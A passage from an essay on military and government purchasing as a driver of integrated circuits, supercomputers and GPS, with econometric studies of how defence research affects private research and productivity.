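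Laws also says that Apollo used 60% of American production in 1963, and NASA makes a similar claim about the world's supply. This is hard to reconcile with that year's shipments of about $16 million, because 60% of that is $9.6 million, well over the cost of all the circuits in the first version of the computer. The claim may be true of a shorter period or of orders that suppliers had yet to fill. Later versions used another 800,000 circuits, bringing Apollo's total to about a million, whereas the whole industry sold roughly 37 million between 1964 and 1966. Apollo's influence was probably greatest at the beginning, when it gave manufacturers a large order and a reason to fix their process. Minuteman and other military projects accounted for much more of the volume.

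### How much the government bought

Slomovic's table of American shipments includes purchases by NASA and the civil aviation agency, so it overstates the military share. The government figures for 1962 to 1964 are estimates that Tilton published in 1971.

| Year | Government purchases ($ million) | Other customers' purchases ($ million) | Total shipments ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
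| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 16 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 41 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 79 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 148 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 228 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 312 | 37% |

History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* gives the same numbers, taken from a 1982 book. Both versions come from Tilton's estimates, so their agreement rules out a copying error but doesn't confirm the data. Charles Fishman gives the government's share in 1963 as 85%. Fifteen out of sixteen is 94%, and the table gives 85% for 1964, so Fishman probably used the 1964 figure for 1963.

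The sources disagree more seriously about 1964. Electronics World surveyed manufacturers and reported that about 65% of that year's sales went to the military, 33% to industry and less than 2% to consumers. Partway through the year, Noyce estimated that military and space uses would account for more than 95%. Some manufacturers may have counted sales to NASA or to companies that built equipment for the government as industrial. If the 65% figure is right, civilian buyers spent about $14 million in 1964 instead of $6 million, and the civilian market opened about a year earlier than the table suggests.

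By all of these estimates, the government was the main customer at first. Its purchases kept growing, but its share fell because civilian demand grew faster. Between 1963 and 1968, government purchases rose nearly eightfold, while purchases by all other buyers rose from $1 million to $197 million.

### How fast prices fell

The learning curve describes how cost falls as a manufacturer gains experience. It assumes that each doubling of cumulative output, meaning everything made so far, lowers the unit cost by the same percentage. If P₁ is the price when cumulative output is Q₁, and P₂ is the price when it has reached Q₂, then

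P₂ = P₁ × (Q₂ / Q₁)^(−b)

and each doubling multiplies the price by 2^(−b). Using this formula requires numbers of circuits as well as sales in dollars. Air Force Systems Command put sales at about 2 million circuits in 1964 and forecast 8 million for 1965 and 27 million for 1966. Dividing the shipments in the table by these numbers gives an average price for each year. For the period before 1964, sales of $20 million at $20 to $40 each imply between half a million and a million circuits. The cumulative totals below assume 0.8 million.

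| Year | Circuits sold | Average price | Cumulative output at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 2 million | $20.50 | 2.8 million |
| 1965 | 8 million | $9.90 | 10.8 million |
| 1966 | 27 million | $5.50 | 37.8 million |

Between 1964 and 1966 the price fell by a factor of 3.7 and cumulative output rose by a factor of 13.5. So b = ln 3.7 / ln 13.5, or about 0.5, which means the price fell by about 30% each time cumulative output doubled. Changing the figure for circuits made before 1964 hardly affects this result. If the 1966 forecast was a fifth too high or too low, the fall per doubling was still between 27% and 32%. Slomovic reproduces a curve for memory chips in the 1970s with a similar fall of 32%.

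Much of the saving came from better yields. A factory makes many chips at once on a wafer of silicon, and processing the wafer costs about the same however many of them work. In the 1970s and early 1980s, typically about 9% of a new product's chips survived all the stages of manufacturing and testing, compared with 26% for a mature product. If everything else stayed the same, that improvement would cut the cost of a working chip by about two-thirds.

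The calculation doesn't prove that volume caused the fall in price. Cumulative output was doubling about every six months, so the price would have followed the same curve if it had fallen only because engineers had more time to improve the process. Civilian circuits were also often cheaper than military ones, so the average price would have fallen as civilians bought more of them, even if no individual circuit got cheaper. But Fairchild overhauled its process when it couldn't meet demand from the Apollo orders, which is some direct evidence that volume mattered.

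### Whether civilians would have bought them anyway

Slomovic considers whether government support merely created the industry "a few years earlier". The telephone system would probably have adopted transistors anyway, and computers would eventually have become so large that their makers needed integrated circuits.

Assuming they paid average prices, civilian customers had bought about 2.6 million circuits by the end of 1965, compared with 10.8 million for all customers. Civilian purchases alone passed 10.8 million in about August 1966. If the government had bought nothing and civilians had bought exactly what they did, the learning curve implies that experience, and therefore prices, would have reached their end-of-1965 levels only eight months later.

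But civilians wouldn't have bought the same amount. In 1964 the average price of a circuit was $20.50, while a company could assemble a simple gate from separate parts for around $6. Civilians bought nearly 13 million circuits in 1966, when the average price had fallen to $5.50. Without government orders, somebody else would have had to buy millions of circuits at a high price, or a manufacturer would have had to sell them at a loss until volume brought its costs down.

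The most likely early buyer was IBM, which in 1960 was the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company. IBM decided against integrated circuits for its System/360 computers and built its own hybrid circuits, which combined separately made components in a small package. It didn't sell a computer with integrated circuits until 1969, according to History of Computer Communications, although the start-up Scientific Data Systems shipped one in 1964. IBM's choice suggests that civilian demand in 1964 would have been small without the government. It also suggests that a delay in integrated circuits would have done less harm than it might seem, since the leading computer maker had a workable alternative.

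It is more plausible that a manufacturer sold at a loss. The trade magazine Electronics (1964) reported that in May 1964 Fairchild cut the price of some circuits for industrial customers from $25 to $5. If costs fell 30% with each doubling of cumulative output, output would have had to grow about 24-fold to produce a cut of that size, so Fairchild was evidently not passing on savings it had already made. Noyce said there were too many companies in the business and that the time had come "to put up or shut up", which sounds as if Fairchild was trying to win a large share of the future market. Texas Instruments and Hughes said Fairchild was just dumping circuits that had failed to meet government specifications.

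These explanations imply different roles for military demand. If Fairchild was pricing for a market it expected to create, a determined company might have opened the civilian market with little help. If it was selling rejects, the low prices were possible only because the government had paid for the production line. Both explanations could be partly true. Fairchild said the cheap circuits differed from its military ones only in working over a narrower range of temperatures, so a chip that failed at the extremes could still work well in an office. By November 1965 industrial customers could buy a Fairchild gate for 99 cents.

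The evidence is good enough to say that government support made the integrated circuit industry grow sooner and faster, probably by a few years. It is much harder to believe that no civilian industry would have appeared without it, because private companies had made the inventions and were already paying for much of the development. Slomovic concludes that the question of whether the government was necessary loses its meaning, because new abilities suggested new uses and new uses encouraged companies to develop new abilities, but that seems too pessimistic.

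Government orders probably also kept more suppliers in business. In the late 1950s the military paid about twice as much for semiconductor devices as private customers did. It also paid while work was still in progress, so small companies had cash before they had finished products. About two dozen companies were selling integrated circuits by 1964, although Texas Instruments and Fairchild together had half of the market. Those early orders didn't determine which companies would lead the industry later. Five of the ten largest American makers of integrated circuits in 1975 hadn't been among the top ten semiconductor companies in 1965. These rankings leave out companies such as IBM that made chips mainly for themselves. One of the five was Intel, whose first microprocessor, a whole central processing unit on one chip, began as a product for a Japanese calculator company.

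### Why the transfer was easy

Civilian customers wanted almost the same circuits as the military, because a logic gate does the same job in an office computer as in a missile. Manufacturers could therefore sell the same design to both. The first commercial product to use an integrated circuit, a Zenith hearing aid, contained an adapted version of one developed for a NASA satellite. Minuteman's custom circuits had fewer other uses, but their makers still gained useful production experience. Slomovic says suppliers more often took this indirect route, using their military experience to make different circuits for commercial customers.

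Military buyers also helped spread the knowledge among several companies. They usually wanted a second source, meaning another manufacturer that could supply the same part if the first failed. New companies often welcomed this, because customers were more willing to adopt an unfamiliar product if a large, established company made it too. Copying wasn't easy at first. When Hall ordered circuits from five other manufacturers in late 1962, only one delivered on time. Two years later Fairchild and Philco, a Ford subsidiary, licensed each other's technology. Philco made most of the circuits for the later Apollo computers, and Fairchild collected royalties.

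Philco got that work partly because other suppliers had found better customers. Burroughs, a computer company, planned to buy 20 million circuits from Fairchild for a single series of computers, about 20 times as many as Apollo used. Manufacturers were short of capacity and no longer wanted to use much of it to meet NASA's exacting requirements, and the government had no way to reserve the industry's output for itself.

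They were also free to sell what they knew. In 1979, when the military accounted for only about 10% of American semiconductor sales, the Defense Department started the VHSIC programme to develop very fast chips for weapons. Like the earlier efforts, it included several competing approaches and regular exchanges of information between contractors. But the department restricted exports, publication and commercial use to keep the Soviet Union from copying the results. By 1988 the programme had cost almost $1 billion, the first generation of chips was going into only one aircraft, and contractors that had invested about $300 million of their own were arguing with the department over what they could sell. Slomovic still expected the technology to reach civilian products, partly because commercial companies were developing similar chips anyway. Intel, which had refused to take part from the start,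 was about to introduce a processor with more than a million transistors.

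## Supercomputers and GPS: from military use to open access

Once integrated circuits were cheap enough, any company could order them from a catalogue. Supercomputers and satellite positioning took longer to reach civilians. A supercomputer cost millions of dollars and had few buyers, and the American government controlled the positioning satellites. Most civilians had to wait until officials made a separate decision to pay for access to supercomputers or to allow access to satellite positioning.

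### The weapons laboratories as customers

A supercomputer is one of the fastest scientific computers of its time. Nuclear weapons designers wanted supercomputers for two kinds of calculation. In mesh calculations, they divided a weapon into small cells and worked out how conditions in each cell changed from one instant to the next. In Monte Carlo modelling, they followed huge numbers of simulated particles, chose the outcome of each collision at random, and added up the results. Halving the cell width in a three-dimensional mesh multiplies the number of cells by eight, so the designers could use almost any increase in speed.

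At first, code-breakers were more important customers than bomb designers. The first computers that American companies made in any quantity, 20 ERA 1103s and 19 IBM 701s, all went to defence customers, according to the National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005). The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, was the main sponsor of fast computers for most of the 1950s. The weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and Livermore, California, were so short of computing power early in the decade that they ran thermonuclear calculations at a Philadelphia factory that made commercial computers.

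In the late 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the laboratories, hired IBM to build Stretch and Sperry Rand to build LARC, two machines meant to be about ten times as fast as anything on the market. The laboratories remained leading customers for the next three decades. FCCSET's *Recommended Government Actions to Retain U.S. Leadership in Supercomputers* (1983), a report by a federal panel, describes the government as a "friendly" buyer that took the risk of buying the first few machines of each new class. These machines came with very little operating software and no programs for doing useful work, so staff at Los Alamos and Livermore wrote their own. The Cray-1, the leading machine of the late 1970s, went first to Los Alamos in 1976. By 1983 the government had bought or leased more than half of the supercomputers of that generation.

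In *The Influence of the Los Alamos and Livermore National Laboratories* (1991), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie concludes that the two laboratories did much to define a supercomputer as the fastest machine of its day at arithmetic on decimal numbers. Code-breakers, who spend much of their time comparing and rearranging patterns of bits, might have ranked machines differently.

MacKenzie finds that the laboratories had much less influence on how engineers achieved the speed. Manufacturers started with machines that carried out one instruction after another and gradually added ways of doing several things at once. A few designers wanted a more radical change, using large numbers of processors in parallel. MacKenzie speculates that the nature of weapons calculations led the laboratories to favour the gradual approach.

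Stretch is a good example of this division of labour. The government paid for a very fast machine, and IBM's engineers worked out how to build it. IBM didn't consider it a success, but reused many of its ideas in the System/360 computers it sold to ordinary businesses. Some of these ideas, such as starting one instruction before the previous one has finished, are now standard in most processors. Civilians were therefore using computers built on ideas from military supercomputers long before most of them had access to the supercomputers themselves.

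Some of the software also had civilian uses. In the 1970s Livermore wrote DYNA3D to simulate underground nuclear tests and work out whether bunkers would survive a missile strike. Car makers can now buy its successor, LS-DYNA, to simulate crashes. Federal agencies distributed many other programs to companies for a nominal fee.

The National Research Council estimates that a given amount of computation cost about the same on a Cray-1 supercomputer as on an Apple II, the most economical home computer of the time. But a Cray-1 cost up to $10 million in 1976, and nobody could buy just part of one. A university that needed only a hundredth of its capacity had to find others to share the cost, or an owner who would let it use theirs.

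### Early attempts at sharing

In 1973 Alvin Trivelpiece, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, asked for proposals for a computing centre that would give fusion researchers the kind of computing power weapons designers already had. Livermore won, and started the service on a CDC 6600 that its own computer centre no longer needed. The fusion centre, now called NERSC, describes itself as the world's first unclassified supercomputing centre. Users at Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and a company in southern California could connect to the centre from their own sites.

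John Killeen, who ran the centre, describes the network in an appendix to the *Report of the Panel on Large-Scale Computing in Science and Engineering* (Lax, 1982), usually called the Lax report. The centre installed a new CDC 7600 in September 1975, and users had filled it by the following March. The centre added a Cray-1 in 1978 and another in 1981. By then, the main fusion laboratories had satellite links that carried 56,000 bits per second, and people at about 35 other places dialled in over ordinary telephone lines.

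These connections were good enough to control a calculation but not to move much data. The first Cray-1's memory held about 67 million bits, which would have taken 20 minutes to send over a satellite link and two and a half days over a slow telephone line. Users therefore left their data at Livermore, started and stopped their programs from a terminal, and looked at graphs of the results. Killeen thought that being able to stop a program and inspect it made finding mistakes at least 100 times faster.

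In 1969 the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began to connect computers at the universities and companies that did research for it. Charles Herzfeld, who was ARPA's director when the project began, later said the project grew out of frustration that the country had few large research computers and that many people who needed them were far away. Each site on the network, called the ARPANET, had a small extra computer that split messages into packets, sent them over leased telephone lines and reassembled incoming messages. This allowed machines of different designs to exchange data.

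The ARPANET only partly relieved the shortage. Its users soon sent each other far more email than anyone had planned. Most universities couldn't join because they had no suitable government contract. The network also added no computing power, so anyone connected to it still needed a computer owner's permission to use their machine.

Outside fusion, weather and climate researchers had the best access to supercomputers. Chemists and astronomers had no equivalent to the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, which served more than 900 people from 80 institutions in a year and reserved 45% of its computing for universities. A panel reviewed larger requests, much as allocation committees do today.

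### What the Lax report found

University access had got worse since the 1960s. NSF ended its programme for campus computing facilities in 1972. At about the same time, IBM stopped giving universities generous discounts, under pressure from competitors and the Justice Department. Several foreign universities had a CDC 7600, the most advanced scientific computer of the early 1970s, but no American university did.

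In 1982 NSF and the Defense Department sponsored a panel under the mathematician Peter Lax to examine the problem. The panel's report includes a partial list of who owned the current generation of supercomputers or had ordered one. Grouping the American entries by owner gives these totals:

| American owners, 1982 | Machines installed or on order |
|---|---|
| Companies | 12 |
| Weapons laboratories, for weapons research | 11 |
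| Weather, climate and space research | 7 |
| Armed forces and intelligence | 4 |
| Fusion and reactor research | 4 |
| Universities | 4 |

Universities thus had about a tenth of the 42 machines. British, French and West German institutions of higher education had six between them. The report's main text says only two American universities had a supercomputer, while the astrophysicist Larry Smarr counts three in an appendix. The counts probably differ because the campus machines had all arrived within the previous year or so.

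In Smarr's account, astrophysicists moved to Livermore or Los Alamos to use the computers there, and some stayed as employees. Others went to the Max Planck Institute near Munich, which had an American-made Cray-1 for physics and astrophysics. Even staff of the weapons laboratories could often get more time for astrophysics in Germany than at home. Visitors worked up to 100 hours a week because they had to finish before they left, and sometimes they couldn't look at their results until they got home.

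Part of the problem was that many academics lacked the security clearance to use the weapons laboratories' machines. Los Alamos told the panel it would be glad to serve outside researchers, but the section of its network open to them had older CDC 7600s and no Cray-1. The laboratory asked for help to get one.

Money was probably a bigger obstacle, since Cray would sell to a university as readily as to an oil company. The panel noted that some supercomputers had time to spare while leading scientists were pleading for access. Los Alamos planned to charge $422.50 an hour for a Cray-1 in 1983. Smarr quotes a rule attributed to the physicist Edward Teller that the hardest problems need at least 100 hours on the fastest computer available. At the Los Alamos rate, 100 hours would have cost $42,250, and paying that from an ordinary grant would have left a researcher less for salaries. Many campuses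 also lacked a fast enough connection to a distant machine.

The panel recommended a national programme to improve access to supercomputers over fast networks, increase research on software and mathematical methods, train users, and develop much faster machines. It did not decide where the computers should go. The government could expand existing centres, put machines in more of its own laboratories and connect outsiders to them, or set up new regional centres at universities.

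Its contributors disagreed about this. Robert Gillespie of the University of Washington argued that connecting universities to existing computers might do more good than buying another one. Kenneth Wilson, a physicist at Cornell who had just won the Nobel Prize, pointed out that researchers would fill any computer they got, so spending $100 million might leave as many people complaining as spending $10 million. He proposed giving every theorist free use of cheaper machines and reserving supercomputers for a few urgent projects, each of which would get a whole machine for perhaps a week. Most people would then not have had to apply for computer time.

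### The campus centres

Wilson nevertheless led the lobbying for new centres. In 1985 NSF announced that it would set them up at Cornell, Princeton, the University of Illinois and the University of California, San Diego. The centres would cost $200 million, and a network would connect them to about 30 other universities, according to Time magazine. Smarr, who had been using the Cray-1 in Germany, took charge of the one in Illinois. Pittsburgh got a fifth centre in 1986.

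Walsh (2010), in *Connecting Minds in a Multimedia Episteme*, writes that the academic centres kept up with the weapons laboratories in computing power between 1983 and 1995, largely because they were willing to install experimental machines. The claim needs other support, because the document is a dissertation plan and Walsh had worked in computing at a university with one of the centres. The first TOP500 list, from June 1993, provides some. The weapons laboratory at Los Alamos ranked first, with a machine that reached about 60 billion operations per second, and the academic centre at Illinois ranked fourth, with a half-sized version of the same model that reached about 30 billion.

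The factor-of-two gap between the best campus computers and the laboratories' best was small, given that most universities had nothing comparable ten years earlier. But the list ranks single machines, and a weapons laboratory typically had several, shared among far fewer people. The typical professor therefore still had much less computing time than a weapons designer.

Time magazine predicted that the campus centres and their network would serve thousands of researchers. The older fusion centre also began giving 5% of its computing time to other sciences in 1983. By 2003, when it was called NERSC, it had more than 4,000 users, who asked for three times as much computing as it could provide. Many more people had gained access, but as Wilson had predicted, more computers didn't end the shortage.

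The campus centres also helped people who never used a supercomputer. NSF required the centres' Cray computers to run the UNIX operating system, which made it easier to move programs between different makes of computer. Staff at the Illinois centre wrote software that let personal computers connect to the new academic network, and later wrote Mosaic, one of the first popular web browsers. The academic network served as the internet's backbone until commercial companies took over that role in 1995. None of this was the purpose of the original grant, so other public computing centres may not produce similar benefits.

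In *Retrospective on the Lax Report* (Deelman, Dongarra and colleagues, 2025), seven computing researchers review the four recommendations. They find that the field has better networks and much broader access, but still has too few trained people, no reliable way of maintaining scientific software, and too few machines designed around scientific needs. Access was therefore the most successful of the four aims, perhaps because a government can improve it quite quickly by buying computers and connections. Training people and maintaining software take decades of steady funding.

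Deelman and colleagues also warn that commercial demand increasingly determines how chips work, making them less and less suited to rigorous scientific calculation. Some researchers still benefit greatly from the largest machines. Amanda Randles, one of the seven, uses them to simulate blood flow through individual patients' vessels, according to Randles Lab's *Retrospective on the Lax Report* (2026).

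### Restrictions on foreign users and buyers

Opening the campus centres worried officials who wanted to keep supercomputers away from the Soviet Union. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration considered barring citizens of Soviet-bloc countries from the centres. Universities objected that they admitted students and visitors on academic grounds and didn't want to enforce restrictions based on nationality. A ban would also have been hard to enforce once people could connect from dozens of other campuses.

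The officials' concern was reasonable, because someone with an account could run a weapons calculation without taking any hardware out of the country, and a centre's staff might not recognise it. But there were few such visitors, and they would have had to apply for large amounts of time and leave their programs on an American computer. In September 1985 President Reagan signed a directive that the results of basic research should stay unrestricted wherever possible unless the government classified them. The directive helped the universities' general case but didn't clearly cover time on a machine.

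The government also restricted exports of the computers themselves. Western Europe made up about 40% of the market for American supercomputers in 1983, and FCCSET wanted quicker export licences so that manufacturers didn't lose customers there. The panel thought these sales mattered for defence too, because profits from one generation of machines helped pay for the next. Strict export rules could therefore weaken the companies that the weapons laboratories depended on.

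In the 1990s, export rules used speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to define which computers were too powerful to sell freely. Ordinary computers kept reaching the limit. In 1999 Apple advertised a new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as a machine that the US government classed as a weapon because it was too fast to export freely to some countries.

Officials responded by repeatedly raising the limit. For civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, India and Russia, it was 7,000 MTOPS in 1996, 28,000 by August 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 a year later. The limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling every 15 months on average. If it had stayed at 7,000 MTOPS, exporters would soon have needed licences to sell ordinary office computers to these buyers.

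Foreign buyers could still get around the higher limit by ordering machines below it and connecting them, because by the late 1990s engineers could build a supercomputer from many cheap processors. The controls had worked better when the only way to get a supercomputer was to buy a complete one from Cray or a few other companies. Current export controls on AI chips also use performance limits, so they face some of the same difficulties.

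### GPS

The Global Positioning System (GPS) began as a Defense Department project in 1973, and the first satellite went up in 1978. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time. A receiver compares that time with its own clock to find out how long the signal took to arrive, and multiplies by the speed of light to get the distance. Its own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, so every distance contains the same error. If the receiver is at (x, y, z), satellite i is at (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ), the speed of light is c and the clock error is b, the measured distance is

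dᵢ = √[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] + cb

This has four unknowns, x, y, z and b, so the receiver needs signals from at least four satellites. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so if the time from one satellite is wrong by a ten-millionth of a second, the distance is wrong by 30 metres.

GPS satellites broadcast an encrypted signal for the armed forces and a simpler one that anyone could receive. The designers had always intended civilians to use the simpler signal. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. Two weeks later the Reagan administration promised that civil aircraft could use GPS free of charge once it was ready. The promise mainly gave airlines and receiver makers a reason to rely on the civilian signal, though people often describe it as the moment when the government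 gave a military system to the public.

Early tests showed that the civilian signal was several times more accurate than the Defense Department had expected. Officials worried that an enemy could use it to aim weapons, so from 1990 the department made the satellites broadcast slightly wrong times to civilian receivers, a policy called selective availability. Military receivers could remove the errors, but a civilian one could be wrong by up to 100 metres horizontally, and occasionally by more. That was accurate enough for a ship in open water but not for a driver looking for the right street.

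The policy soon caused problems for the government. American forces had too few military receivers in the Gulf War and bought thousands of civilian ones, so the Defense Department temporarily switched the errors off. Engineers also found a way to correct them. A receiver at a known location can calculate the error in each satellite's signal and broadcast a correction to other receivers nearby. The US Coast Guard paid for a network of such stations to remove the errors that the Defense Department was adding.

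In 1996 President Clinton announced that the government intended to end selective availability within ten years. It did so on the night of 1 May 2000, and civilian receivers became up to ten times more accurate almost immediately. The armed forces had by then shown that they could block the civilian signal in a single region, so they no longer needed to make it less accurate everywhere. In 2007 the government decided to buy future satellites that couldn't add the errors.

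### Decisions, delays and the cost of another user

The government could open up GPS with a single order, because the satellites were already in orbit and people already had receivers. Civilians still waited 22 years after the first satellite launch, and nearly 17 after Reagan's promise, to get the full accuracy of their signal. Part of that delay was technical, because the system wasn't fully operational until 1995, but the last five years were purely a matter of policy.

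It is harder to say how long access to supercomputers took. NSF announced the campus centres nine years after the first Cray-1 reached Los Alamos, and more than 20 years after IBM and Sperry Rand delivered Stretch and LARC. But universities had good computers in the 1960s and lost ground when the funding stopped, so they did not spend the whole period waiting for the military to release the technology. Access also came separately to different groups, rather than through one official's decision. Trivelpiece arranged it for fusion researchers, NSF arranged it for university scientists in general, and oil companies bought their own machines.

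An additional GPS user costs the government nothing, because receivers only pick up signals and don't interfere with each other. But when one person uses an hour of a supercomputer's time, nobody else can use that hour. Even running nonstop, a Cray-1 could handle only 87 projects of 100 hours each in a year. A government that wants to keep supercomputers open to more people therefore has to keep buying them, and Congress or an agency can end access by not replacing them, as NSF did in 1972.

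Computing time for training AI models is limited in the same way as time on a Cray-1, because hours given to one user are unavailable to others. An open-weight model is more like the GPS signal, since another download takes nothing from existing users, although each user still needs access to chips to run it.

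## What studies find about civilian gains from defence research

Integrated circuits and GPS are famous because civilians came to use them. Far fewer people remember VHSIC, the Pentagon's expensive and heavily restricted chip programme. Success stories are therefore a poor guide to how much civilians gain from a typical dollar of defence research. Economists have tried to estimate this with data on whole industries, regions and contract programmes, which cover failures as well as successes.

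### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing government research funding with private research spending across industries can mislead about the effect of public money, because officials choose where that money goes. If they favour fields where private research would have grown anyway, public money will look more effective than it is. It will look less effective than it is if they support struggling industries.

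The true effect on private research could also be negative or positive. When the government spends more, private research may fall (crowding out), perhaps because both need the same few specialist engineers, or it may rise (crowding in). A company that sets up a laboratory for a military contract can also use it for its own projects, and its rivals may learn from the results. Contracts also help companies that can't borrow enough to pay for risky research.

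*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) uses defence budgets to find changes in public research funding that are unrelated to an industry's prospects, because these budgets rise and fall mainly with wars, elections and terrorist attacks. American spending on defence research fell from over 0.8% of GDP in the late 1980s to 0.45% by 2001, then rose to 0.59% by 2008, after 9/11 and the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq.

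These swings affect some industries much more than others, so Moretti and colleagues calculated

predicted defence research in an industry = the industry's usual share × the country's total defence research budget

Suppose a country adds $1 billion to its defence research budget after an attack. If aerospace usually gets 40% of such money and textiles 1%, the predicted increase is $400 million for aerospace and $10 million for textiles. If private research then grows unusually fast in aerospace, compared with aerospace in countries whose budgets didn't change, the public money is the likely cause. Economists call a predicted increase used this way an instrument. The researchers took the shares from American and French records, because an industry's share in its own country might reflect how well the industry was doing there.

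They applied this method to data from 1987 to 2009 on 26 industries in 26 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They looked only at research that companies carried out, and divided it by who paid for it.

### How much private research follows

In the preferred estimate from a study by Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 10% more government-funded research in an industry leads to 5.2% more privately funded research the following year. They reported the same overall range, 5–6%, in the working paper and the journal article (2025). The effect is very probably positive, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2% to 9.2% based on the working paper's standard error.

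A simple comparison without the instrument gives less than 2%, so using the instrument raises the estimate. The estimate should have fallen if governments had mostly supported industries whose research was already doing well. Moretti and colleagues think governments may tend to support industries whose research is lagging, although errors in the data could produce the same pattern.

They also followed about 12,500 French companies between 1980 and 2015, comparing each company with itself before and after it received public money. A 10% increase in public money led to only 1.2% more private research, and the 95% confidence interval just includes zero. The 5–6% in the abstract therefore applies to the international data, not to the French companies. Part of the difference may be that comparing individual companies misses what their rivals learn. When the researchers grouped the French companies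 by industry, the estimate rose to 3.5%.

The effect in dollars depends on how much public funding an industry already has. At average spending levels in the OECD data, one extra public dollar brings in about six private dollars, compared with about 64 cents in American aerospace. Both calculations use the same percentage effect, but private research was nearly 12 times as large as public research on average and only 1.2 times as large in American aerospace. Defence money goes mainly to industries like aerospace, so the lower figure is probably a better guide to the effect of a typical defence dollar.

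One objection is that a war also makes companies expect more orders. An aircraft maker might have increased its research after 9/11 because it expected to sell more military planes, whether or not it received a research contract. To test this, the researchers repeated the analysis using military spending on pay and equipment instead of research. Neither predicted private research, which weakens the objection.

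A more serious limitation is that "private" research means any research companies pay for themselves, which can include military projects. If Lockheed pays for work on a fighter it hopes to sell to the Air Force, that counts as private research. Some of the private research that defence spending prompted may therefore have produced better weapons and nothing civilians could use.

### Other countries and productivity

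Public research in one country also seems to encourage private research in the same industry abroad. When governments in similar or nearby countries spent 10% more on research, companies spent between 1.5% and 9.1% more, depending mostly on how Moretti and colleagues defined similarity. A measure based on education levels showed no clear effect. Private research abroad had either no effect or a negative one. The researchers suggest this difference may arise because governments require publication or fund more basic work, although secrecy makes both less likely for defence projects. The finding on foreign public research is less secure than the domestic one, because they didn't use the instrument for foreign governments' spending.

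The last step was to measure productivity, meaning output that can't be explained by extra workers or equipment. If defence research rises by one percentage point of an industry's output, annual productivity growth rises from 0.98% to 1.06%. That would be a very large increase in spending, since American defence research averaged only 0.53% of output. The researchers estimate that the actual increase in defence research after 9/11 raised American productivity growth by 0.005 percentage points a year. Over twenty years, that would make the economy about 0.1% more productive.

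This is a small gain, but the calculation leaves out effects that take decades and any benefits to other industries. These omissions matter a great deal for computing, because most organisations that benefit from a better chip don't make chips. The calculation also leaves out what taxpayers could have done with the money, and counting that would make the gain smaller.

### American research contracts in the Second World War

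Effects that take decades to appear are easier to see in an older programme. Between 1940 and 1945, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) signed over 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars. It paid for work on radar, early computers, rockets and penicillin. Before the war, the federal government had funded very little research outside agriculture. At the wartime peak, it funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

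Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, divided the country into clusters, each consisting of one type of technology in one county. They measured OSRD's involvement in each cluster by the share of its 1941 to 1948 patents that OSRD had funded, then compared patenting across clusters from 1930 to 1970. OSRD didn't choose its contractors at random, but it was looking for quick military results, and before the war patenting had grown at similar rates in the clusters that later received a lot of money and those that received little. That makes it more believable that the contracts caused the later difference in patenting.

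By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters produced 40–50% more patents a year than clusters without OSRD funding. Among the funded clusters, doubling the OSRD share was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT ran the main radar laboratory, communications patents rose nearly 30-fold during the war and then fell, but by 1965 they were more than ten times the pre-war level. In the published article, Gross and Sampat (2023) report the same 40–50% difference and say the effects lasted until at least the 1970s.

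The effects of this five-year programme lasted surprisingly long. Most of the later growth came from companies that had never held an OSRD patent, and from inventions that didn't cite one. New companies started in these clusters and others moved in, perhaps because skilled workers, suppliers and customers were already there. The effect was about as large in places that received little government research money after the war as in places that received a lot.

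This last comparison doesn't quite rule out continued military support. Gross and Sampat measured later support by the share of patents that came from government-funded research, which leaves out ordinary purchases. Fairchild's patents, for example, would count as private even though Apollo orders helped build its business. Some clusters may therefore have kept growing because the government was buying their products.

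Part of the gap between clusters also came from invention moving around the country, since patenting fell in clusters that had received little OSRD money. To check whether the country as a whole gained, Gross and Sampat compared American patents with British and French ones. In the fields where OSRD had been most active, American patenting grew over 40% more than British and French patenting, relative to fields that OSRD hadn't funded. That suggests a national gain, but Cold War contracts in electronics could explain some of it.

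### Ruttan's case for military procurement

Economists who study research budgets can miss technologies that grew mainly because the military bought them. In *Military Procurement and Technology Development* (2005), the economist Vernon Ruttan looks at purchases as well as research. He argues that military demand drove five general-purpose technologies, meaning ones that many different industries build on.

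| Technology | What military or related programmes paid for | Ruttan's view of what would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Wind-tunnel research, early jet engines, large orders | Much slower development |
| Nuclear power | The atomic bomb, submarine reactors | No nuclear power industry |
| Computers and semiconductors | Most early computers, chip factories and orders | A delay of at least ten years |
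| Internet | The ARPANET | A long delay, as nobody else would have paid on that scale |
| Satellites | Missiles that could also launch them | A substantial delay |

Boeing's first jet airliner, the 707, is one of the clearest examples of a civilian gain from defence research. In the late 1940s Boeing's engineers wanted to build a passenger jet, but the company doubted that early sales would cover the development cost. The Air Force then ordered a jet tanker to refuel its bombers in flight, and that contract paid for much of the engineering the airliner needed.

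Nuclear power is a more mixed example. In 1950 the Navy chose a reactor cooled by ordinary water for its first nuclear submarine, which led directly to an early power station in Pennsylvania. By the mid-1960s water-cooled reactors were the industry standard, before engineers had properly tested the alternatives. Construction costs then quadrupled in little more than a decade, and American utilities ordered no new plants between 1978 and when Ruttan was writing. Military demand may have created the industry but also left it with a design better suited to submarines than to commercial power.

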